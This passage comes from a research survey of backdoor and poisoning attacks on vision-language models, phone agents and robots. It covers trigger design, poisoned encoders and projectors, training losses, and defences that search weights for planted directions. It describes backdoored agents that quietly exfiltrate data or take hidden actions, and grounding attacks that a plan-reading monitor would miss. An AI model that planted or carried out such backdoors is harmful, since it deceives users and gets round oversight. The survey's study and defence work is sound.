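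Physical experiments can poison a much larger share of the data than this. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which tests a defence, poisoned 30% of the data to teach a two-armed robot to make unsafe movements when it saw a red bottle cap, a round block or a checkerboard.

A demonstration on a real robot does not always test a backdoor. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) includes a demonstration on a low-cost arm, but the movements were scripted, and the paper leaves a measured test of the poisoned model for future work. The trigger also combined the arm's starting pose with words in the instruction, so even a successful test would not show that an object in view could set off the attack.

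### Triggers on a screen

Phone and computer agents use screenshots to choose where to tap or what to type, so the trigger reaches the model without any change in light or viewing angle. This makes them easier targets in one respect, but the attacker has the difficulty of getting the trigger onto someone else's screen.

*AgentRAE* (2026) uses notifications to put the trigger on a phone's screen. An attacker who cannot edit the pixels on a stranger's phone may still be able to make it display a notification, which then appears in the agent's next screenshot. A picture on a web page could presumably deliver the trigger to an agent that browses the web.

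*VisualTrap* (2025) targets visual grounding, the step where an agent turns a plan such as "tap Send" into a position on the screen. When the trigger is on the screen, the backdoored model picks the trigger's position instead. The written plan can still be correct, so a monitor that reads only the plan would miss the attack. For example, the agent might plan to close a pop-up but tap a button that installs an app. The researchers suggest that an attacker could release a model with poisoned grounding for other developers to build agents on.

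In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked phone agents with triggers that were only partly visual. Each trigger combined certain words in the user's request with a condition that arose during the task, which could be an earlier scroll, the number of steps so far, or something on the screen such as a pop-up. When both were present, the agent took one extra action, which sent out details of the phone, deleted a folder or opened a malicious website. It then carried on with the task, so the user would see the request completed as usual.

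They first tried simpler triggers that depended only on the request. A fixed sentence set off the attack every time, but it reduced the share of steps on which the agent chose the right kind of action during ordinary work from 97.0% to 74.6%. With the combined triggers, the share was 96.1%. They had changed the training loss so that the model's internal features formed a separate group for each trigger, much as MTAttack does for its image patterns.

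On average, the agent chose the attacker's action 99.7% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack needed a fairly high poison rate, with success above 90% only when the rate exceeded 5% and much lower at 1%. These figures do not show how well a phone agent learns a visual trigger, because two of the three conditions did not involve the image and all three included the user's words.

Cheng and colleagues gave the agents stored screenshots from past sessions and checked whether the next action matched the expected one, so the tests did not delete folders from any phone. They also wrote every action as a call to a software tool, which let the agent issue commands in the background. An agent that could only tap and type could not delete a folder silently, though it could still open a malicious website in full view of the user. Requiring the user to confirm each deletion might also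 block the attack, unless the agent were allowed to press "OK" itself.

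## Does a trigger still work on images and questions unlike the poisoned ones?

An attacker who poisons a set of street photographs cannot control what people later upload. Users may send a scanned drawing or a dim picture of a kitchen, and they may want a one-word answer or three paragraphs. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the data in use a domain shift. It can stop a backdoor's trigger from working or make the payload appear without the trigger.

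### Poisoned paintings, ordinary photographs

*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares several researchers with VL-Trojan, tested whether a trigger still works on images unlike the poisoned ones. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on image descriptions, 5% of them poisoned so that a trigger would make the model mention a banana. Before training, they used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw the training pictures in two styles. One was expressionist, with vivid colours and simplified shapes, and the other, which they call realism, had cold, muted colours and fine detail. They then tested the model on ordinary photographs.

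To measure the shift, they used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text before and after the change, then took the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. This gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It was about 0.6 for the redrawn pictures.

The table shows how often six older triggers worked on COCO photographs. The rates without a shift come from the study's first version, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

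| Trigger | Trained on original pictures | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on "realist" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise blended over the whole picture | 99.82% | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| Small patch | 99.52% | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| Frequency pattern | 90.52% | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| Optimised patch plus trigger words (DualKey) | 76.72% | 97.36% | 39.94% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 70.22% | 0.84% | 0.86% |
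| Pattern generated for each picture (InputAware) | 53.20% | 32.70% | 7.50% |

Only the blended noise kept working in both styles. The patch worked almost every time without a style shift but mostly failed after either one. The patch-poisoned model still captioned clean photographs well, with its CIDEr score falling only from about 89 to 83.

Liang and colleagues score each attack by dividing its success rate after the shift by its rate without one, capped at 1. This overrates weak attacks. InputAware scores 0.61 on the expressionist pictures although it worked less than a third of the time. The frequency pattern's published score of 0.73 seems to be a mistake, because it matches the result of dividing by the warp's original success rate. Dividing by the pattern's own rate gives 0.57.

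### Why the patch failed

One of the two explanations Liang and colleagues offer is that a trigger carries over best when it is distinctive and doesn't depend on a particular image or model. The blended noise fits this description, while the warp and the frequency pattern depend on the picture they alter. But the best text trigger in the study was a string of rare symbols optimised against a model, so distinctiveness probably matters more than independence.

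Their other explanation is that the trigger competes with the picture's real content for influence over the answer. Heatmaps of the patch-poisoned model support this, showing that on ordinary photographs the patch still drew some of the model's attention but the rest of the scene drew more. A blended-noise trigger has an advantage because it weakens the real content across the whole picture.

The toy readout from earlier suggests a simpler reason. It scores 0 on clean training pictures and 1 on triggered ones by using the weights *w* = *d*/|*d*|², where *d* is the trigger's shift in the features. Suppose that ordinary photographs differ from the redrawn pictures by a shift *s*. A triggered photograph then scores

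$$w \cdot (s + d) = 1 + \frac{s \cdot d}{|d|^2}$$

The extra term can be as large as |*s*|/|*d*| in either direction. If the change of style is a tenth as large as the trigger's shift, it moves the score by at most 0.1. If the two are equally large, the change of style could cancel the trigger or make a clean photograph score as high as a triggered one. A trigger that covers the whole picture has a larger *d*, so it can tolerate a larger change of style.

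The same calculation suggests that the attacker can fix this by adding clean photographs to the training set. The readout must then score 0 on those photographs too, which requires *w* · *s* = 0, so the extra term vanishes.

Liang and colleagues' mixing experiment fits this prediction. The patch worked 7.68% of the time when all the training pictures were expressionist, and 87.56% of the time when 2% of them were replaced with originals. With realist pictures, the same share of originals raised the patch's success rate from 14.32% to 44.50% and the frequency pattern's from 1.00% to 66.90%. Some of the originals may have carried the trigger, which would also have raised these rates.

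The near-total failures in the table may therefore be unusual in practice. A developer who downloads a poisoned set of paintings will probably mix it with ordinary photographs, which may make the backdoor work again.

Some results follow no pattern. DualKey worked 1.20% of the time when 20% of the pictures were expressionist and 99.34% when 98% were. Something other than style must have affected those runs, so small differences between attacks in this study don't mean much.

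### Different questions and answers

Liang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo shorten or lengthen the training questions, then tested four kinds of text trigger. Inserted words, sentences and symbols still worked at least 96.93% of the time on Flickr30k, according to the study's supplementary material. Rewriting the question in Shakespearean English worked at most 23.52% of the time.

Changing the length of the training answers did less harm to the image triggers, and sometimes helped. After training on longer answers, the warp trigger worked on 97.23% of Flickr30k photographs, up from 81.30%. InputAware's success rate rose from 48.40% to 78.81% with longer answers but fell to 26.11% with shorter ones.

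A tougher test uses questions that different people wrote for a different dataset. Zhong and colleagues ran this test on their backdoors, which react to a contradiction between the picture and the question. They trained models on one of two question sets, VQAv2 and GQA, and tested them on the other. When the contradiction came from an edited picture, the attack still worked at least 92.38% of the time. When it came from a changed word in the question, the success rate depended on which set the model was trained on. For example, the attack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 with changed object names fell from 99.83% to 77.93% when the model was trained on VQAv2 and tested on GQA, but only from 99.21% to 97.22% the other way round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models learn a more general rule from GQA's more structured questions.

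Models trained to react to a wrong colour usually ignored a wrong object, and vice versa. The attack success rate in these tests never exceeded 20.81% and was mostly below 10%. Each model had learned to detect one kind of contradiction, so an attacker who wanted both to work as triggers would have to include both in the poisoned data.

### Covering up the right answer

Liang and colleagues used their second explanation to design an attack called MABA (multimodal attribution backdoor attack). MABA uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to a given answer, to find the regions that support the correct caption. It then lays half-transparent yellow ovals over those regions. The ovals hide some of the evidence for the right answer, so the model is less likely to ignore the trigger. An extended version also puts rare symbols around important words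 in the question.

Across three models (OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2) and both changes of style, the average score was 0.27 for the patch and 0.61 for MABA. The paper gives these averages as 0.318 and 0.682, which don't match the individual scores in its table, but the improvement is about the same size. MABA did poorly on BLIP-2, with scores of 0.21 and 0.26.

The older blended-noise trigger easily beat MABA, averaging 0.98 or more. Liang and colleagues prefer MABA because they consider noise over the whole picture easy to notice. They may be right, but MABA's yellow ovals may be easy to notice too.

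The study's best-known claim is a 97% success rate at a poison rate of 0.2%, measured on COCO captioning after fine-tuning on 350,000 examples from several sources, 700 of them poisoned. At that poison rate, the supplementary material lists success rates of 95.32% for MABA, 99.98% for the extended version, 99.48% for the blended noise and 81.32% for the patch.

The patch result also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set. In the smaller training set, the patch worked 24.12% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% and 75.22% at 1%. That set appears to be the one used for VL-Trojan, where 0.5% was 116 examples, so 1% would be about 230. In the larger set, the patch worked 81.32% of the time with 700 poisoned examples, which were only 0.2% of the data. But the two sets contained different kinds of data, so this is not a clean test.

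None of these attacks worked on LLaVA, where the highest success rate was 3.20%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA having fewer trainable weights (about 3 million, compared with about 1 billion in OpenFlamingo) and propose training fewer weights as a defence. That is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues' patch worked on LLaVA-1.5 even though they trained only its projector.

### Planting a backdoor without the original data

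A malicious supplier may have a copy of a good model but not the data its developers used, and further training on other data could damage it. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with an attack called VLOOD. As in TrojVLM, which came from the same team, a small patch makes the model insert a fixed sentence into an otherwise accurate answer. The attacker trains the model on 3,000 public image-text pairs and a poisoned copy of each, so half of the data carries the trigger.

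VLOOD replaces the ordinary training loss with

$$(1-\lambda)\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big)$$

Here 𝓛_clean and 𝓛_poison are the ordinary losses on clean and triggered examples, and VLOOD adds three parts:

- **Preserving clean knowledge.** The term 𝓛_keep compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. For each clean image, it penalises any difference between the two models' probabilities for the next word.
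- **Keeping the answer consistent with the image.** Like TrojVLM's extra term, 𝓛_match compares the vectors for the predicted words with those for the correct words, which here include the attacker's sentence. It applies only to triggered images.
- **Shifting the balance.** The weight λ changes during training. If the model does better on clean examples than on triggered ones, λ rises and training concentrates on the triggered ones. If it does worse, λ falls.

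Lyu and colleagues tested these parts separately on BLIP-2, using captions for Flickr8k photographs. The unmodified model had a CIDEr score of 113.5.

| Loss | Payload on clean images | Payload on triggered images | CIDEr on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With clean-knowledge term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| With consistency term | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
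| With shifting balance | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| All three (VLOOD) | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

Training with the ordinary loss produced a backdoor that also activated on most clean images. The clean-knowledge term stopped these false activations but also erased the backdoor, because it kept the model too close to the original. The shifting balance contributed most to separating clean images from triggered ones, and the clean-knowledge term then restored the quality of the captions.

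The consistency term's contribution is harder to explain. Removing it lowered the CIDEr score on clean images from 115.0 to 103.7, although the term only involves triggered images. The score on triggered images barely changed (110.7 with the term and 108.8 without). The term may work indirectly, by affecting how λ changes.

VLOOD also inserted the sentence 99.9% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. It lowered the CIDEr score on clean images from 117.8 to 113.0 for MiniGPT-4 and from 98.5 to 94.9 for InstructBLIP. A simple patch attack on the same data lowered these scores to 87.7 and 84.4. VLOOD reduced question-answering performance more than captioning performance, lowering BLIP-2's score on VQAv2 from 66.1 to 60.9. The model produced the payload on 98.3% of triggered images and 0.7% of clean ones.

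The shift in these tests is much milder than the one in Liang and colleagues' redrawn pictures. For captions, Lyu and colleagues trained on COCO and tested on Flickr8k or Flickr30k, or trained on Flickr8k and tested on COCO. All three datasets contain everyday photographs with short descriptions. For questions, they switched between OK-VQA and VQAv2, which both ask about COCO photographs. The results show that a supplier doesn't need the victim's exact data, but not that everyday photographs would be enough to backdoor a model that reads medical scans.

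### Newer models, familiar tasks

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* provides the best recent evidence on newer models. It describes an attack that teaches the model a general rule instead of a fixed reaction. Each poisoned training image has a small second picture in the corner, and its caption describes that picture instead of the main one. After training, the attacker can choose a new caption and make a trigger for it. The trigger can be faint noise that produces features similar to those of a small picture of the desired scene.

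The researchers poisoned a set of 3,500 captioned images, then tested the models on Flickr photographs with triggers that had not appeared in training. The faint noise trigger produced a caption close to the attacker's choice 86.00% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and about 78% to 80% on Qwen3-VL. The small visible picture did about as well, but its success rate is misleading because an unpoisoned model also described the picture 43.33% of the time. With the faint noise, an unpoisoned model produced a caption close to the attacker's choice only 1.67% of the time.

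Simple triggers are still unpredictable on newer models. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on clean examples plus 5% as many poisoned ones, each with a white patch at a random place in the image. The patch worked about 80% of the time when they trained and tested on VQAv2, but less than 1% of the time when they trained and tested on GQA.

Most of the tests still involve captions and short answers. *FreqDoor* uses BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA for these tasks. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how a backdoor passes from one model to another, using the same tasks and models including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5.

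Triggers could behave differently in long conversations. The backbone rereads the image tokens before each reply, so a trigger in the first message could still set off the payload ten messages later, or the intervening text could stop it from working. ImgTrojan's attack uses only two messages. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes several backdoors that work across many messages, including some that spread the trigger over the user's questions, but they target text-only models. When a conversation includes several pictures, it is also unclear whether a trigger in one would corrupt an answer about another. The robot and phone experiments come closest to testing this, since those models receive a new picture at every step.

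High-resolution images are another gap. If someone adds a 20-pixel patch to a photograph 1,344 pixels wide, an encoder that shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels shrinks the patch to 5 pixels, a size at which TrojVLM worked less often. An encoder that kept the full size and divided it into 14-pixel squares would preserve the patch, but the patch would cover about four of 9,216 squares, rather than four of the 576 in a 336-pixel image. LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL can both take larger images than LLaVA-1.5, but the training pictures in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* were only 224 pixels wide, so neither model had to learn to find a small trigger in a large photograph.

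## Which part of the model holds the backdoor?

Training can only plant a backdoor in weights that it changes. If a developer freezes the encoder, poisoned data can plant a backdoor only in the projector or the backbone. A malicious supplier can instead alter only the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* measured how much the choice of trained parts matters by poisoning LLaVA-1.5 several times with the same patch trigger and a 5% poison rate, each time updating some parts and freezing the others.

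### Training one part at a time

The table shows how often the patch produced each payload. Without the patch, the payload appeared at most 3.0% of the time.

| Parts that training updated | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful compliance | "Car" becomes "banana" | Describes the Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Backbone | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
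| Backbone and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Forced refusal worked in every run, even with the backdoored encoder attached to the original projector and backbone. This is surprising because the encoder writes no text, yet the assistant reproduced the attacker's 18-word refusal exactly. The encoder had apparently learned to turn triggered pictures into image tokens that affect the backbone much as a written instruction would.

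A backdoor that makes the model describe the Mona Lisa works best in the encoder. If the encoder turns a triggered photograph of a kitchen into tokens like the Mona Lisa's, the unchanged backbone will describe the portrait. A poisoned backbone still receives the kitchen's tokens and has to ignore nearly all of them. The concept swap works best in the backbone, probably because the backbone only has to replace one word, while the encoder has to change how the car is represented without affecting the street around it.

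Where the backdoor sits therefore depends on the payload and on which parts of the model the developer or attacker trained. The Mona Lisa payload succeeded much more often when the encoder was trained than when the backbone and projector were trained together, which contradicts the statement in *BackdoorVLM* that success rises consistently as training extends to the backbone and projector.

The training method can matter as much as the choice of which parts to train. When the researchers updated the backbone and projector with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the Mona Lisa payload's success rate rose from 59.5% to 93.6%. A gap of a few points between rows means little, given how much the benchmark's repeated runs differed.

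The last row doesn't show where the backdoor sits when all three parts change, and it could be spread across all of them. Suppose the trigger's effect on the answer is the product of three gains, one for each part. Each gain starts at 1, and the payload appears once the product reaches 8. Training one part alone has to raise its gain to 8, but training all three only has to double each. In the second case, restoring the original encoder, projector or backbone would cut the product to 4 and disable the backdoor, although no single part would contain all of it. Swapping original parts into a poisoned model one at a time would show how close a real assistant comes to this.

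### A poisoned encoder and the assistants built on it

BadVision, the attack in Liu and Zhang's *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), exploits the reuse of encoders. The attacker downloads a public encoder, alters it and publishes the result. This takes a few thousand ordinary photographs, but the attacker doesn't need to know which assistants developers will build on the altered encoder.

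The goal is to make every triggered photograph look like one target picture to the rest of the model. Let *f*₀ be the original encoder, *f* the altered one, *x* a photograph, *x̃* the same photograph with the trigger, and *x*ₜ the target picture. Leaving out a term meant to hide the backdoor from a detection method, training minimises

$$-\operatorname{mean}\big[\cos\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, f_0(x_t)\big)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\big[\cos\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big)\big]$$

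Minimising the first term pulls the features of triggered photographs towards those of the target. Minimising the second keeps the features of clean photographs where they were, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Before training the encoder, Liu and Zhang also optimise the trigger, a faint noise pattern, so that the original encoder already moves the features of triggered photographs part of the way towards those of the target. Training then needs to change the encoder's weights less.

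The noise worked reliably only with the altered encoder. On COCO photographs, the features of clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.286 to those of the target image, a cat lying on a carpet. With the original CLIP encoder, adding the noise raised the similarity to 0.548, and LLaVA-1.5 described the target 21% of the time. With the altered encoder, the noise raised the similarity to 0.850, and LLaVA-1.5 described the target every time. For clean photographs, the altered encoder's features had a similarity of 0.952 to the original encoder's.

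The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures across five datasets, both with the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and with the EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.4 points on clean pictures but by 77.6% on triggered ones. The 77.6% figure understates the damage because LLaVA could get some answers right by guessing. It still answered about 35% of questions correctly on two of the benchmarks, but more than a third of the questions there had yes-or-no answers. It got 54% of the yes-or-no questions right, about the rate expected from chance, and 14.73% of the open-ended ones.

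Since the backbone is unmodified, the assistant can also sustain the deception over a conversation. If it misidentifies an image as a cat, it can answer follow-up questions about the cat's colour or toy, whereas a backdoor that inserts a fixed sentence can only repeat that sentence.

Liu and Zhang prepared the backdoor with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and it also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version without further backdoor training. In the larger model, it activated 100.0% of the time with the trigger and never without it. This is expected, because both versions use the same frozen CLIP encoder. Attacks on other parts have to start again for each model and may work less well on the next one. In the same comparison, ImgTrojan's success fell from 86.3% on the smaller model to 65.7% on the larger one. Liu and Zhang's result only covers assistants that keep the encoder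 frozen. Developers who train the encoder with the rest of the model, as the Qwen team does, would change the poisoned weights.

Two other groups have rerun BadVision and got different results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured 96.88% success, with 2.73% false alarms on clean images. In *BackdoorVLM*, the attack reached 52.7%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder with the same payload. According to the benchmark, BadVision did worse because it trains the encoder without using the language model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the encoder until the language model writes the attacker's answer.

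That is plausible, but the reason may be simpler. According to the benchmark, all its training-level attacks used one image trigger, which its table lists as the patch. If that applied to BadVision too, the attack lost the optimised noise on which its first stage depends. BadVision did preserve the assistant's ordinary question answering best, scoring 76.5 against the original's 76.7, while ordinary encoder training lowered the score to about 75.8.

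### Why attackers like the projector

Many attackers train only the projector, though *BackdoorVLM* did not. *FreqDoor* does so because the encoder and backbone are far larger and take more compute to train. Yang and colleagues' reason is that a developer could catch changes to a public encoder or backbone by comparing the weights with the official release.

*ProjLens* (2026) is the most detailed study of what a poisoned projector learns. It fine-tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, with about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and planted a different backdoor in each run. The triggers in the last two rows failed.

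| Payload | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Noise over the whole picture | 91.80% |
| Added sentence | Green patch 14 pixels wide, always in the same place | 98.30% |
| Describes a flying pink elephant | Small red prohibition sign, placed at random | 97.00% |
| Harmful compliance | Oil-painting style | 82.00% |
| Refusal | Green patch 7 pixels wide | 1.50% |
| Refusal | Faint noise in a square 14 pixels wide | 7.65% |

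The backdoor for harmful compliance lowered the assistant's score on a test for invented objects from 80.2 to 62.5 and its score on visual mathematics problems from 24.3 to 17.7, which would make a developer suspicious. The other three backdoors changed these scores by at most 2.4 points.

The failures make sense because LLaVA's projector applies the same small network to each image token separately, so it cannot combine weak signals from neighbouring tokens. A trigger has to change individual tokens strongly, or change so many that the frozen backbone responds to the combined effect. A 7-pixel patch covers at most a quarter of one of the encoder's squares. Backdoors that succeed with less poison, such as the one Zhang and colleagues planted through the projector with 30 examples, used a larger patch.

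The projector doesn't receive the question either, so it cannot detect a trigger word or one of Zhong and colleagues' contradictions between question and picture. A backdoor with that kind of trigger would have to rely on the backbone to detect it.

### Looking for the backdoor in the projector's weights

*ProjLens* first tested whether triggered pictures look different after passing through the poisoned projector. It averaged each picture's tokens and trained a small classifier to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. Based on its precision and recall, the classifier was right on roughly 71% to 98% of pictures for the four successful backdoors and about 50%, no better than guessing, for the two failed ones.

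They conclude that a backdoor forms only if the projector gives triggered pictures distinct features. The two failures support this, but among the successes, more distinct features didn't reliably mean a higher success rate. The oil-painting trigger was the easiest to classify and had the lowest success rate, while the prohibition sign was the hardest to classify and worked 97.00% of the time. Averaging 576 tokens probably hides a small sign that the backbone can still find. The classifier also used only the projector's output, so its results don't show whether the encoder had already separated the pictures.

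Next they looked for "trigger neurons", units in the projector's middle layer that stay quiet for ordinary pictures and fire for triggered ones, but found none. For the refusal backdoor, the distribution of activity across all the neurons was almost identical for clean and triggered pictures. This is only limited evidence against trigger neurons, because the overall distribution would not change if one neuron became more active and another became less active by the same amount, and a handful of unusual neurons among thousands would be hard to see in it. Noise spread over the whole picture is also the kind of trigger least likely to have its own neuron.

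They then studied the changes that poisoning made to the weights. Each of the projector's two layers is a matrix, and the difference between the new matrix and the old one can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each piece measures how far the input *x* points along one direction, *v*ᵢ, and pushes the output along another, *u*ᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest piece accounted for only about 20% of the total change for three of the backdoors and less than half for harmful compliance, so the list of strengths did not reveal the backdoor. Deleting the strongest pieces could still disable it. The table compares scores on triggered pictures before and after the researchers deleted the two strongest pieces from one layer. The last column gives the poisoned model's score on clean inputs.

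| Backdoor and score | Poisoned | Two pieces deleted, layer 1 | Two pieces deleted, layer 2 | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (correct answers) | 6.0% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Harmful compliance (harmless answers) | 28.9% | 81.1% | 52.2% | 99.2% |
| Pink elephant (CIDEr, unscaled) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Added sentence (CIDEr, unscaled) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

After the deletion, the assistant with the refusal backdoor again answered as well as it did on clean pictures. For the two captioning backdoors, the scores stayed far below those for clean pictures, and they don't show whether the backdoor survived or the deletion damaged the captions. Deleting the strongest pieces can also remove useful skills, because those pieces contain part of what the projector learned from clean examples.

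Adding pieces to the original projector had the reverse effect. The refusal backdoor never worked with only the strongest piece, but it worked 75.4% of the time with the three strongest pieces in both layers and 89.1% of the time with the best reconstruction. The refusal backdoor therefore depends on a few directions, even though training changed the weights in many.

Yang and colleagues compared poisoned projectors with cleanly fine-tuned ones and similarly found that removing a few directions that poisoning had redirected cut attack success to 0%, but those directions alone produced little attack success. The two results are consistent if the backdoor also needs some of the directions that ordinary training would have produced anyway, since the strongest pieces in *ProjLens* would include them. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues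 (2026) found another sign of poisoning. Small disturbances to a backdoored projector hurt its performance on clean data more than they hurt a clean projector's.

### A push in one direction

To see how these weight changes affect a picture, *ProjLens* passed the same encoder output through the old and new projectors and subtracted the results, which gives a shift for each image token. The shifts mostly pointed the same way, for clean and triggered pictures alike. The average similarity between the main directions for clean and triggered pictures was 92% for the refusal backdoor and over 99% for the others.

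The backbone's word vectors closest to the refusal backdoor's direction include those for "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the attacker's refusal. The poisoned projector seems to shift the representation of every picture slightly toward that refusal. However, the shift is measured from the projector before any fine-tuning, so it may include things learned from clean examples, such as a habit of giving short answers.

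The hint would also explain why the refusal became more likely on clean pictures. Its average probability per token (a geometric mean) rose from 13.3% to 50.9%. Even at 50.9%, a refusal of 20 tokens has a total probability of only 0.509²⁰, or about one in 750,000. The assistant kept answering normally because it wrote the most probable token at each step.

The projector pushes tokens from clean and triggered pictures in the same direction, but only triggered pictures produce the refusal. The researchers propose that the size of the push explains the difference, and that it depends on the token's norm, which is the length of its vector as it leaves the encoder. Within a picture, the size of a token's shift and its norm had a correlation above 0.95. The researchers suggest that the trigger changes the norms of some tokens, so that the projector pushes them far enough to change the answer.

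As a hypothetical example, suppose the poisoned projector pushes each token towards refusal by 0.1 times the token's norm, and the backbone refuses when the average push exceeds 1.2. In an ordinary picture every token has a norm of 10, so the average push is 1.0 and the assistant answers the question, although it is closer to refusing than it was before the poisoning. Noise over the whole picture raises every norm to 13, so the average push becomes 1.3 and the assistant refuses.

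A small patch would fail under this rule, because doubling the norm of one token out of 576 raises the average push only to (575 × 1.0 + 2.0) / 576, or about 1.002. But the green 14-pixel patch worked almost every time, so for such triggers the backbone would have to respond to the most strongly pushed token instead of the average. The patch's push of 2.0 would then cross the threshold. A smaller patch that raised the norm from 10 to 11 would have a push of 1.1 and fail, much as the 7-pixel patch did. However, any ordinary photograph containing a single token with a norm of 13 would also trigger the refusal.

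The only evidence for the norm explanation is a correlation that would probably appear without any backdoor. If a layer is linear, changing its weights by Δ*W* shifts a token *x* by Δ*Wx*, so a token twice as long in the same direction moves twice as far. LLaVA's projector isn't quite linear, but clean fine-tuning could easily produce a similar correlation. A more direct test would be to shrink the tokens of a triggered picture to the norms they have without the trigger and see whether the refusal disappears, then stretch the tokens of a clean picture and see whether a refusal appears.

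The direction of a token's vector may well matter more than its length. The projector's weights respond to direction, and the earlier toy readout separated triggered pictures from clean ones by direction alone. There is much stronger evidence that a few weight directions carry the refusal backdoor, because the researchers removed and restored those directions and saw the behaviour change.

### One projector, several kinds of input

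Some assistants also accept sound or video, and their projectors convert every kind of input into vectors for the same backbone. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned the projectors of two such assistants, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, using only one kind of input. They could then trigger the payload with a different kind, and this worked more than 95% of the time in most tests.

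The poisoning creates a small region in the projector's output that leads to the attacker's answer. The attacker alters a picture or recording until the projector maps it into that region, even if no poisoned example was of that type. A developer who tested the assistant only with the type of input used to poison it could therefore miss other ways to trigger the backdoor. Unlike a fixed patch, the altered inputs must be optimised, so the attack is a cross between a backdoor and a test-time adversarial image. The payload never appeared on clean inputs, and the poisoned projector's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those of a clean one.

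### A text backdoor that a picture can set off

The backbone can also carry a backdoor planted entirely through text. In *Under the Skin* (October 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues used only poisoned text to fine-tune 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, leaving the vision encoder unchanged. A trigger in the user's words then produced a payload such as a refusal.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that an altered picture could often set off a text-triggered backdoor even when the user's text didn't contain the trigger. This is possible because the backbone receives words and image tokens as vectors in the same space. If a picture produces tokens close enough to the trigger's vectors, the backbone may react as though the user had typed the trigger. The researchers call this backdoor infection, although the picture doesn't change the model.

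The effect varied widely. Each picture's score was the rise it caused in the payload's frequency, as a fraction of the rise caused by the text trigger. Most scores were above zero, and a few exceeded 1, meaning the picture worked better than the text. But a score just above zero is a small effect, so mostly positive scores don't establish the paper's claim that the pictures reliably activate the backdoor. In a separate test on eight models, the search found no suitable picture within its time limit on three. On two of the other five, it succeeded for only 4 of 100 photographs.

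The attacker also needs the model's weights and must know the text trigger. Someone who can type the trigger has little use for a picture, unless the service filters text or someone else writes the question. An altered picture can also mislead an unpoisoned model, so the backdoor's contribution is the effect that remains after subtracting what the same search achieves on a clean copy.

Even so, the result widens the risk from a poisoned text model, because an assistant built on one may inherit a backdoor that images can trigger. The assistant's design may matter. Some models keep image features out of the sequence of word vectors and feed them to the backbone through separate cross-attention layers. In preliminary tests, a model built this way appeared more resistant.

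## Does a backdoor survive later fine-tuning and safety training?

A developer who downloads a poisoned assistant will often train it further before using it. Papers may say that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" without distinguishing three kinds of training. Clean fine-tuning uses ordinary captions, questions or tasks. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or to prefer harmless answers. Adversarial training searches for something that provokes the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. Nearly all the evidence on image triggers is about clean fine-tuning.

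### Why clean examples can miss the trigger

Clean examples contain no trigger, so their loss never penalises the payload directly. A backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, and the toy readout from earlier shows when that happens. Suppose clean images vary along the trigger's direction with a standard deviation of σ, and the correct score for all of them is 0. Training on them with learning rate η shrinks the weight along that direction by a factor of about 1 − ησ² per step. After *t* steps, the response to the trigger is roughly

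$$e^{-\eta \sigma^2 t}$$

times its original size. If ησ²*t* is 3, only 5% of the response remains. If clean images vary a tenth as much along the trigger's direction, σ² is 100 times smaller and the same training leaves 97%. The triggers that are easiest to plant, because they change images in ways that photographs rarely vary, should therefore also be the hardest to remove with clean data.

### Two papers that disagree

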